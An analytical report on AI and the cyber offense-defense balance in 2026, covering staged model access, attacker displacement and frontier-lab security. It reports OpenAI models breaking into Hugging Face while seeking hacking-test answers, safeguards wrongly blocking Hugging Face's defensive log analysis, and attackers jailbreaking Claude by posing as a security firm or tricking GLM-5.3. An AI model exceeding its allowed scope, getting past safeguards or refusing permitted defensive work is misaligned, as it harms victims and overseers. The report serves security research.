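The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future attributed about a quarter of the malware control servers it detected in 2020 to Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. That count is weak evidence of harm, because professional testers run the same kind of server. We also can't tell from it what criminals would have done without these tools. Skilled groups can write their own, but less skilled ones would probably have managed fewer attacks.

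These tools probably helped organizations that tested themselves and fixed the flaws they found, and hurt those that did neither. It is hard to say whether the help outweighed the harm, since nobody has counted the break-ins that testing prevented.

### Teaching agents to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) extend the supporters' argument to AI in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They consider an attacker who wants to profit from many victims, doesn't care which ones, and so can tolerate a high failure rate if each attempt is cheap.

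Zhuo and colleagues doubt that model developers can keep attackers from using AI. Removing exploits from the training data doesn't help much, because finding flaws takes general reasoning about code. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and attackers can cheaply retrain one to stop refusing harmful requests. Filters that check one request at a time miss attacks split into harmless-looking steps. The researchers conclude that defenders need agents that attack the defenders' own systems, to predict which flaws criminals will use. They would confine these agents to audited test networks and use the findings to train other agents that can only defend.

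Zhuo and colleagues also argue that access controls fail because restricted models leak or somebody else rebuilds them, but their own attacking agents could leak too. A leak does little harm if the agents are no better than what criminals already have. But an agent far better than the criminals' own tools would teach defenders the most and also do the most damage if it leaked.

The opposing view is that exploit-writing and live intrusion mostly help attackers. A developer who can make a program crash usually knows enough to fix it, and the models in Mozilla's search system only have to produce a test case that reproduces the problem. An attacker also needs an exploit that works reliably, gets past the other protections and goes unnoticed. A criminal can use an intrusion agent on a new victim every hour, while a defender may use the same agent to test a network only a few times a year.

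This seems right for reliable exploits and techniques for avoiding detection, but less so for intrusion agents as a whole. An agent that tries to break into a company can find problems that no search of source code would reveal, such as a reused password or an alarm that nobody answers. Such an agent is useful to companies that fix what it finds. Other companies gain nothing from it and still face criminals who use the same kind of agent.

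### Rehearsing against a detector

Attackers can use a defensive tool like a detector to practice evading it. Suppose an antivirus program catches 99% of the variants of some malicious program. An attacker who can't test in advance gets caught 99 times in 100. An attacker who buys the antivirus program can try variants in private until one passes, which takes about 100 attempts on average, and send only that one. If the victim's copy works the same way, it will miss that variant too.

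Improving the detector from 99% to 99.9% raises the average number of attempts needed to evade it from 100 to 1,000. If an AI model can write a variant for ten cents, the attacker's cost rises from $10 to $100, which would deter hardly anyone. Criminals have long tested their files against detectors before using them. A service called Scan4You checked files for them against dozens of antivirus programs, without passing samples to the antivirus companies, until the police shut it down. A US court convicted one of its operators in 2018.

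A detector favors defenders most when it depends on information that only they have, because attackers can't rehearse as well against something they can't buy. A company can plant a fake password that no employee would use and raise an alarm when somebody tries it. It can also compare today's activity with its own records. An attacker may own the same detection software but won't have those records, so they can't be sure what will look unusual.

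### Detection against deception

Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, argues in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026) that AI favors defenders in any case. Attackers have to deceive and defenders have to detect, he says, and AI models are good at recognizing patterns but poor at producing anything original and cunning. Automation therefore lets attackers do more, faster, without making any single operation more likely to succeed. Large organizations have the most to lose and the most data for a detector to work with, so the defender's advantage should grow with the stakes.

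Maschmeyer tests this on three cases. In 2025 an AI system called XBOW topped a ranking of hackers on the bug-bounty site HackerOne, but mostly by reporting many simple flaws. Later that year, Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 organizations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work but got into only a few of the organizations, mainly with well-known tools that a good defender can recognize. A small group also used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. The group needed more than 1,000 prompts, and a month earlier another group had stolen over 15 times as much data without AI.

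These cases fit the theory but test it only weakly. Maschmeyer treats the Chinese campaign's failures as a sign of AI's limits without saying how many of the 30 organizations a human team would have broken into. The amount of data stolen in Mexico depends partly on what was there to steal. He also suggests that better defenses could explain the lack of major AI attacks, but it could equally be that attackers hadn't yet learned to use the models well.

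More data doesn't always make detection easier. If a network records 10 million events a day and a detector wrongly flags one in 100,000, the staff get 100 false alarms a day. A larger network produces more false alarms at the same error rate, so the benefit of more data depends on how well AI can sort them.

An intrusion in July 2026 is a better test, and its results are mixed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that autonomous agents broke into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, collected passwords and keys, and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Despite some decoy activity, Hugging Face detected them because an AI model was sorting its security alerts and several signals fitted together.

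The incident supports the claim about detection, although the alarm came after the agents had spread. It counts against the claim about attackers, because the intruders combined stolen credentials with zero-days and did not rely on well-known tools alone. OpenAI later revealed that the intruders were its own models, which were looking for answers to a hacking test.

Models have since become much stronger. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built. But nobody was defending that network, so we can learn little about deception from the result. A better test would put a trained monitoring team on the same network and compare how often it catches AI and human intruders.

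Until someone runs that test, Maschmeyer's theory is plausible for organizations that watch their networks closely but unproven against the best models. Maschmeyer also assumes that defenders adopt AI as readily as attackers and patch the flaws it finds, and he expects poorly defended organizations to become more vulnerable.

### Who gets in

Giving defenders a tool early is meant to give them an advantage they wouldn't otherwise have. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. These were sensible choices, because a fix to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including people who will never have access to Anthropic's model.

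A water utility's configuration mistakes are different, since only the utility can correct them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the June expansion added companies in power, water, health care and communications. Organizations had by then spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

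Both companies have since replaced hand-picked lists with tiers that people can apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three since October, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest. OpenAI, which had started with a limited preview in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), now has two tiers under the name Daybreak:

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
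|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organizations | Responding to break-ins, studying malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Reviewing code, responding to break-ins, checking fixes |
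| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits |

The tiers roughly follow the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. Independent researchers can get the lower tiers, but neither company lets them apply for the higher ones. All of Anthropic's tiers include its Mythos models, but OpenAI says its Blue members get its newest models only with the ordinary safeguards, so independent researchers are worse off with OpenAI.

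Small testing firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier, but those without a recognized accreditation or a published discovery must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government, which might deter a power company outside the US from applying.

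A clinic with no security staff would gain little from membership in any tier. It could benefit if a contractor used the model on its behalf. Anthropic allows this with separate approval, while OpenAI doesn't allow it under Daybreak but has a separate program for partners. For small organizations, these rules on contractors probably matter more than the rules on who can join.

### How long the head start lasted

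The head start Glasswing gave defenders ended when attackers could download a comparable model. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai then released it to everyone.

Some of Glasswing's first partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement on April 7, so they had a head start of five months or slightly more over GLM-5.3. The organizations that joined in June had about 87 days, which is less than the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. Anyone who joined when the tiers opened in October had no head start.

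The gap between restricted and open-weight models is hard to forecast. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models matched restricted ones from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reports a similar gap for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

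But AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview made. In July, open models seemed far from doing so. AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best restricted models did so about half the time. GLM-5.3 came out only weeks later.

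Restricted models keep improving, so each new one can give defenders another head start of a few months. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore goes too far in arguing that open models have ended the dispute over restricting access. It is less clear how useful those months are. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has questioned whether the first head start was needed. In the autumn he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been free to download in April, since little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out.

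A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October made Lambert reconsider his view. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely but nervously stands by it, and concedes that "fine" may undersell the disruption. He also fairly points out, as Xiao and colleagues did, that an exploit is only one step in an attack. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months fixing flaws with better models, so a quiet September doesn't show that April would have been quiet too.

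### When safeguards stop the defenders

A company with access to a model may still be unable to use it for defense. After the break-in, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. It finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

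Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it benefits from telling this story, but its description of the problem is specific and credible. It also says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises choosing a capable model and testing it before an emergency. Approval for a program like Anthropic's Defense tier might also have helped, though Anthropic warns that the model may refuse permitted work even for approved users.

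The safeguards do stop some attackers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple tricks to try to make GLM-5.3 help with simulated attacks. The tricks worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The test comes from Anthropic, a competitor, and the Chinese hackers of 2025 had got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company. Still, the difference is large. It also means an attacker blocked by one model can now turn to another, as Hugging Face did.

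People disagree about what this means for open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, as saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face had the engineers and hardware to run a large model during a crisis, which most hospitals lack.

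### Organizations that invest little

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call such defenders "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

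Neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble when attacks took skilled labor, skilled attackers were scarce, and the police caught some of them. Suppose an attack on a clinic has a 2% chance of producing a $20,000 ransom, so it brings in $400 on average. If each attempt takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time, the attacker loses money. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $50, the attacker makes an average profit of $350. To make the attack unprofitable again, the clinic would have to cut the chance of success to below 0.25%, an eighth of what it was.

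Murphy and Stone also point out that research on the offense-defense balance tends to assume that defenders will respond when attackers invest more. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the outcome depends heavily on this assumption. If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 zero-days. If a better tool lets both sides find all ten, that number falls to zero, but if only the attacker uses the tool, it rises to eight.

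Many companies won't invest in security until they've suffered an attack. Even then they may invest too little, because their customers bear much of the harm from a data leak. More access to AI models won't change that. Organizations that lag in security are more likely to benefit from protections that require no effort from them, such as software that updates itself, or hosting with a company that repairs its own servers. But many also have their own software that nobody else maintains, and it will remain exposed.

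### The verdict on access

Access is useful for deciding how to release a tool but is a poor criterion for classifying it, because the advantage can disappear the day a competitor publishes a model. The value of a head start depends on what defenders repair before it ends. Glasswing's head start was probably worth a lot to companies that could fix their own code, and much less to the volunteers who had fixed only a few hundred of its thousands of findings by September. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source organizations, a small sum next to the model credits it committed. Spending more on repairs would probably have made the five-month head start more valuable.

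A developer planning staged access should assume it has about five months, possibly less. It should give access first to people who can change widely used software that updates itself, and soon after to contractors who protect many small organizations. It should approve incident responders before they need the tool.

Once a free model can do a task as well as a restricted one, refusing to help with that task mainly inconveniences defenders who follow the rules. Developers should then relax the restriction for approved users, but keep restricting tasks that their newer models do better than free ones. They should open up reliable exploit-writing and detection evasion last, because defenders can do most of their work without them.

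## Whether attackers move to other routes

A security technology helps defenders overall only if it reduces the total harm from attacks or makes attackers spend more to do the same harm. A fall in one kind of flaw, such as Android's memory errors, doesn't show this by itself, because attackers may have moved to another route, which is called displacement.

If an attacker can reach the same goal by n routes with costs c₁ to cₙ, the cheapest one sets the price:

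attacker's cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Making the cheapest route more expensive therefore helps only until another route becomes the cheapest.

Suppose 100 gangs each attack one company a year through a browser flaw, at a cost of $10,000. They expect different ransoms, spread evenly between $10,000 and $35,000, and each attack does $50,000 of damage. A safer browser then makes this route too expensive for all of them. The result depends on what the next route costs:

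| Case | Cost of next route | Browser attacks | Other attacks | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safer browser | – | 100 | 0 | $5 million |
| Full displacement | $10,000 | 0 | 100 | $5 million |
| Partial displacement | $20,000 | 0 | 60 | $3 million |
| Deterrence | $40,000 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Browser attacks fall to zero in all three cases, so counting only those makes the cases look equally successful. With partial displacement, most attacks continue by other routes, but the remaining gangs pay twice as much, so the balance has still shifted toward defenders.

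The answer also depends on whose harm is counted. A bank may be glad to buy a product that only diverts criminals to another bank, but a government that paid for it would not have reduced the total harm.

### Where attackers used zero-days in 2025

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual review of zero-days, offers some evidence that attackers move to other targets. It counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, but the targets have changed. In 2025, browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the total, their lowest share so far, while business software and equipment accounted for a record 43, including 21 in security and networking products.

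These totals don't show that the same attackers moved from browsers to business equipment. Just over half of the zero-days that Google traced to state espionage groups targeted security products and devices at the edge of a network, such as routers. Companies that sell spyware to governments kept targeting phones and browsers. A government that wants to read a journalist's messages gains little from a flaw in a corporate firewall. Spies may also have chosen network equipment for its own advantages, since most of it can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders.

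Displacement is easier to see within the attacks on browsers. The sandbox escapes from 2025 that Google examined were all built around particular operating systems or graphics chips, and none relied on a general weakness in the sandbox itself. The attackers had the same goal as before but went around the part that browser makers had strengthened. The displacement was probably partial, because an exploit for one maker's graphics chip works only on devices with that chip.

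The number of zero-days can rise because defenders are doing well, since attackers may then need more flaws for each attack. Several phone attacks in 2025 needed three or more in sequence. If the number of attacks fell from ten to five but each needed three flaws instead of one, the number of zero-days would rise from ten to 15. Charrier and colleagues also warn that attackers have become better at hiding, which may explain part of the fall in browser zero-days, and that their own count for edge devices is probably too low.

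### Passwords instead of flaws

An attacker who can get in with a stolen password has no reason to use a software flaw, even if they can find zero-days, so better software doesn't make this route any harder. During security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them did it by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

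*Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) cites data from Verizon and Mandiant showing that attackers have moved since 2021 from easier techniques, such as logging in with stolen credentials, to harder ones. Verizon also found about 25% fewer breaches that depended on tricking a person. We might have expected the opposite, with attackers turning to passwords and phishing as software improved. But better protection for logins may have pushed them toward software flaws. If so, displacement runs in both directions, and a company that closes only one of these routes will gain less than it expects.

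### What an exploit costs to make

If a defense works, attackers' tools should become more expensive. In *Security Technology Arms Race 2021*, Dowd (2021) divides the cost of an exploit into discovering a flaw, developing a reliable way to use it, and keeping the exploit working as the software changes. Dowd was then research director at Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for governments.

He gives the example of a new employee who worked on Chrome around 2013. The employee found nothing for six months, then four flaws in two weeks. Developing the first exploit took two months, and each of the others took a week. Including the time spent finding flaws, the first exploit took about eight months and each additional one about a week and a half. If Google had fixed one of these flaws, the attacker would have lost a week and a half of work. If Google had changed Chrome so that the technique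 behind all four exploits stopped working, the attacker might have needed another two months to develop a new one. How much work attackers must do therefore depends much more on whether they can reuse a technique than on how many flaws defenders fix.

Sandboxes and other isolation multiply the cost of an attack, because an attacker needs a separate exploit to get past each barrier. Frequent updates make exploits more expensive to maintain, which is why Dowd calls stockpiling them "largely a myth". This and the RAND study's finding that flaws stayed secret for almost seven years on average can both be true, because a flaw can survive an update that breaks the exploit for it. An old flaw therefore isn't necessarily cheap to keep using.

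Dowd concluded that most attackers could no longer afford this kind of tool. As an example, he said there was no market for stolen iPhones, because a stranger has almost no chance of unlocking one. The lock has made theft less profitable, but a market remains. Thieves still sell locked phones for parts, and some send the owner a fake message from Apple to get the passcode.

He also predicted that attackers would replace memory errors with flaws in cryptography, web software, network protocols and program logic. He admitted that he had been forecasting the decline of memory errors since 2004. In 2025, memory errors made up about 35% of the zero-days in Google's review, compared with 75% of zero-day exploits in an earlier Google estimate. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of products, so they are only weak evidence for his forecast.

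### What exploit prices can show

Some brokers publish what they will pay for exploits. Crowdfense, which resells them to governments, offered at most $3 million for an iPhone exploit in 2019 and $5 million to $7 million in 2024. Healey and Jain treat rising prices as a sign of progress, because attackers who can't get in by easier routes have to buy zero-day exploits.

A higher price suggests that iPhones have become harder to break into, but more government customers could also have driven it up. These are also advertised offers, not completed sales, and a broker may advertise a high price to attract attention. A fall in price could mean that AI has made exploits cheaper to write, or that buyers have found an easier route and no longer want them.

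The price of one product also doesn't show what the alternatives cost. If a spy can read the same messages by buying the owner's cloud password for $500, it makes no difference to that spy whether breaking into the phone costs $3 million or $7 million. Prices would be more useful if brokers listed similar products for phones with and without a new protection. If the price doubled for phones with memory tagging and stayed the same for older phones, the protection would be a likely reason.

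### Healey and Jain's framework

Healey and Jain, who work on this at Columbia University, define winning as shifting advantages away from attackers and making the change last. They set out what people should observe if this were happening, in three categories: threat, which covers how attackers operate; vulnerability, which covers how weak systems are; and consequence, which covers the harm. They rely on figures that security companies and governments already publish. Some of their indicators and first findings are:

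| Category | If defenders are winning | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | They detect intruders sooner | From over 400 days in 2011 to about 12 |
| Threat | Attackers rely more on zero-days | From 62% of exploited flaws in 2020 to 70% in 2023 |
| Vulnerability | More applications are free of well-known types of flaw | From 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025 |
| Vulnerability | Companies fix serious flaws sooner | From a median of 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024 |
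| Consequence | There are fewer incidents | About 6.5 times as many as in 2008 |
| Consequence | Each incident costs less | Median loss about 15 times that of 2008 |

Threat and vulnerability have improved, but the consequences have become much worse. Healey and Jain suggest that better defenses drive weak attackers out of business and leave "fewer but fiercer predators". A simpler explanation is that companies do far more of their business on computers than they did in 2008, and may report more of their incidents, so losses could have grown even though the average system became safer. Ransomware gangs' revenue, one measure of harm, did fall by 35% in 2024, although the number of victims was at or near a record.

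Some of the harm may also have moved from large companies to small ones. Since 2008, the largest companies have become a third less likely to have an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely. This is consistent with attackers giving up on well-defended companies and looking for easier ones, but small businesses have also put more of their work online, which could also explain their increase.

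The framework's main weakness is that several of its indicators have two possible meanings. Healey and Jain consider it good news when attackers exploit new flaws sooner, because quick repairs may be forcing them to hurry. But AI could also make attackers faster, even if defenders haven't improved. Healey and Jain try to deal with such ambiguities by looking for several indicators that agree. That helps, but the vulnerability figures could all improve even if every attacker switched to another route, so the measures of harm deserve the most weight.

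### Few exploited flaws, many more attacks

The figures for the first half of 2026 were reassuring. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited ones, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, hardly more than the 196 and 194 he gives for 2024 and 2025. He warns that evidence of exploitation often emerges late, so these numbers could still rise.

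Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI. This rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for flaws in general. But these are flaws that somebody reported and published. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI and uses it secretly won't disclose that AI was involved, so the figure can't show how much AI discovery has helped attackers.

The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. This appears to show attackers getting faster, but the breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) suggests a different explanation:

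| Time from publication to exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31 days, or before publication | 38% | 39% |
| 32 days to a year | 26% | 32% |
| One to two years | 10% | 11% |
| Over two years | 26% | 19% |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month barely changed. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than two years old. Attackers may have had more recent flaws to choose from.

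Later counts show a similar gap between discovery and exploitation. Rosendahl's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026) reports that by the end of September the number of published flaws was up 105% on the previous year, while the US cybersecurity agency's list of exploited flaws had grown by 37%. A third of the flaws on that list dated from 2025 or earlier. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the same list by November 27, 45% more than in 2025. Townsend's *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter.

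The number of attacks, however, seems to have risen sharply in the autumn. On November 3, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still seen no increase in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were combining cheap open models with software that security testers had designed for authorized break-ins. They exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys, and the agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

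Japan's figures are more dramatic. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day from April to June. The increase in separate attacks was probably smaller, because one break-in at a cloud provider can lead hundreds of its customers to file reports. Many of the attacks are thought to involve AI, but *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) notes that old systems and weak security still let attackers in.

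Timing explains part of the difference between the two accounts. VulnCheck's figures stop in June, and attackers couldn't download a model comparable to Mythos Preview until the end of the summer. The sources also count different things. If attackers use 200 flaws against five companies each, they cause 1,000 break-ins. If AI agents let them use the same flaws against 40 companies each, break-ins rise to 8,000 while the number of exploited flaws stays at 200. A list of exploited flaws also leaves out break-ins that use a forgotten key.

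### Separating one technology from the rest

None of these figures isolates the effect of one technology, because both sides gained several new tools in 2026.

Comparing companies that adopt a technology with those that don't would help, but displacement can distort the results. Suppose half of a country's companies install a new login system, and break-ins rise over the next year from 100 to 150 at those companies and from 100 to 300 at the others. The system appears to have halved break-ins, but it may have led some attackers to target the unprotected companies instead. If each group would otherwise have had 300 break-ins, the system prevented 150 of 600. If each would have had 225, it prevented none, because the total would have been 450 either way.

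It would be better to compare whole industries or countries that adopt the system at different times. Attackers can still move from one country to another, but moving takes effort for a gang that knows one language and has its money-laundering contacts in one country.

### The verdict on displacement

The criterion is right in principle, because the purpose of security is to reduce harm and not to reduce one kind of flaw. It is hard to apply because nobody can observe what attackers would have done without the technology. Four measurements would make it much more usable:

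1. The cost of the cheapest way in. Each year, testers or AI agents would try to reach the same goal in similar networks by any route, and record what they spent.
2. The number of victims by route of entry, as a share of the organizations at risk.
3. Losses by size of victim, to reveal harm that has moved from large companies to small ones.
4. Prices from completed sales, for stolen passwords and router exploits as well as phone exploits.

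The first of these would be the most valuable because it measures the offense-defense balance directly. If a safer browser doesn't raise the testers' total cost, displacement is complete for that kind of network. AI agents should make such tests cheap enough to repeat before and after each new defense.

Without such measurements, a buyer can at least estimate how much money and effort the attacker's next-best route would take. A safer browser does little for a company whose employees share a password, and much more for one that has already secured its logins and network equipment. Some attackers don't switch routes, though. Spyware makers still need to get into phones, and they have responded to better defenses by building longer and more expensive chains of exploits.

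## What the criteria imply for security work around frontier AI laboratories

Someone who wants to steal a particular AI model can't switch to another victim the way a ransomware gang can, so if the company that built it closes one route in, they will try another. Frontier AI laboratories, the few companies that train the most capable models, should therefore prefer defenses that still work when attackers change routes.

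A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the asset that gets the most attention. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that anyone who has them can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. A thief also needs the model's architecture, which is easier to steal, and enough computing power to run the model, which costs little compared with training. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent for a model to produce about 750 words.

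A laboratory also has to protect its research code and results, which would show a competitor how to build the next model. Someone who can change the training systems could sabotage a model or give it hidden behavior without stealing anything. The machines that AI agents run on hold passwords and execute code that no person has read. These machines need a barrier that keeps attackers out and the agents in, since the intruders at Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's own models. Laboratories have to guard against their own models as well as criminals, competitors, governments, and employees who are dishonest or under pressure.

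### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the strongest attack each should stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Largest operation RAND had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
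| 4 | The most capable states, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary defenses might take five years. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most laboratories had just finished level 2 and were working on level 3. Laboratories don't publish this information, so outsiders can only guess.

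Later work has concentrated on level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 people from laboratories, data centers, chip suppliers and national security who are planning how to reach it. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level-5 building for running finished models, which RAND says engineers could build today with proven technology. Some of its data links are one-way, and formally verified protocols control what passes between its parts. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A government agency could probably accept those limits, but a laboratory whose researchers change their models every day could not. The design is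 least practical before a model's release, when the model is most valuable to a thief.

### A fast defender that can't undo a theft

A laboratory runs its own servers and can install a fix within hours, so it can keep its patch gap much shorter than a hospital's. It has the source code of its own software and can search it privately for vulnerabilities. It also has strong AI models before anyone else does, including models it hasn't released.

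A frontier AI laboratory attracts government hackers and depends on a lot of software that other people write. If someone steals a copy of its model weights, the laboratory can't cancel the copy the way a bank cancels a stolen card, and fixing the flaw afterward doesn't get it back. If the chance of a theft is 5% a year, the chance of at least one in five years is about 23%.

The harm from one theft shrinks with time. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that Chinese AI is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. A stolen model might therefore put a Chinese laboratory less than a year ahead of where it would have been. But an intruder who keeps access can steal the next model too.

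A test in December 2026 showed how cheap attacks on a well-protected network could become. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, with no human help. The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

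Both costs are well below the $1,000 budget that RAND assumed for an amateur attacker. RAND's levels rate attackers by their staff and money, so those numbers need revising now that a hobbyist can afford original security research.

A well-run laboratory should still be harder to break into than this network. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no person or AI model was responding to alarms. The machines lacked recent fixes and one of the usual Windows protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The lack of defenders probably matters most. Without them, a failed attempt costs the attacker only another $168, but defenders who noticed it could cut off the attacker's access. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, also reports limits to what the model could do against real software and hardware.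 The model solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rates as hard, but none in the category above.

### An attack through a supplier

A laboratory's advantages help much less when an attack arrives inside someone else's software. In May 2026, an attacker abused the release process of TanStack, a popular family of open-source web programming libraries. Sharma reports in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

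OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware reached two employees' computers and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced the certificates as a precaution, so Mac users had to update their apps by June 12. It found no evidence that the attacker had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. CrowdSec, a security company, lost more. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that someone used an access token linked to the same attack to copy about 170 of its private repositories through a former employee's account.

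After an earlier attack on another library, OpenAI had begun configuring its machines to reject package versions that were too new, which gives other people time to notice a malicious one. This defense would have worked, but the two computers didn't have it yet.

The setting conflicts with the goal of installing fixes within hours. A laboratory that installs every update immediately will also install malicious ones, but waiting a week leaves known flaws open for that week. A reasonable compromise is to wait by default but install fixes for serious flaws early, once a person or a model has checked the code changes.

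### Ranking five uses of AI

Suppose a laboratory can spend three months of AI and engineering time on one kind of security work. This table ranks five options by how much harder they would make it for a capable state to steal the weights, allowing for whatever they give attackers:

| Rank | Use | Main benefit to the laboratory | What attackers could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proving a small isolation component correct | A barrier that better attackers can't break by finding more bugs | Almost nothing |
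| 2 | Searching its own code for flaws | Private repairs within hours | Nothing, unless the findings leak |
| 3 | Rewriting exposed parsers in a memory-safe language | No memory errors in the safe code | Hints about flaws in the old version, if others still run it |
| 4 | Speeding up patches for shared open-source software | Safer outside software | Hints from each published fix |
| 5 | Building exploit generators | Evidence of which flaws matter | The generator, if it leaks |

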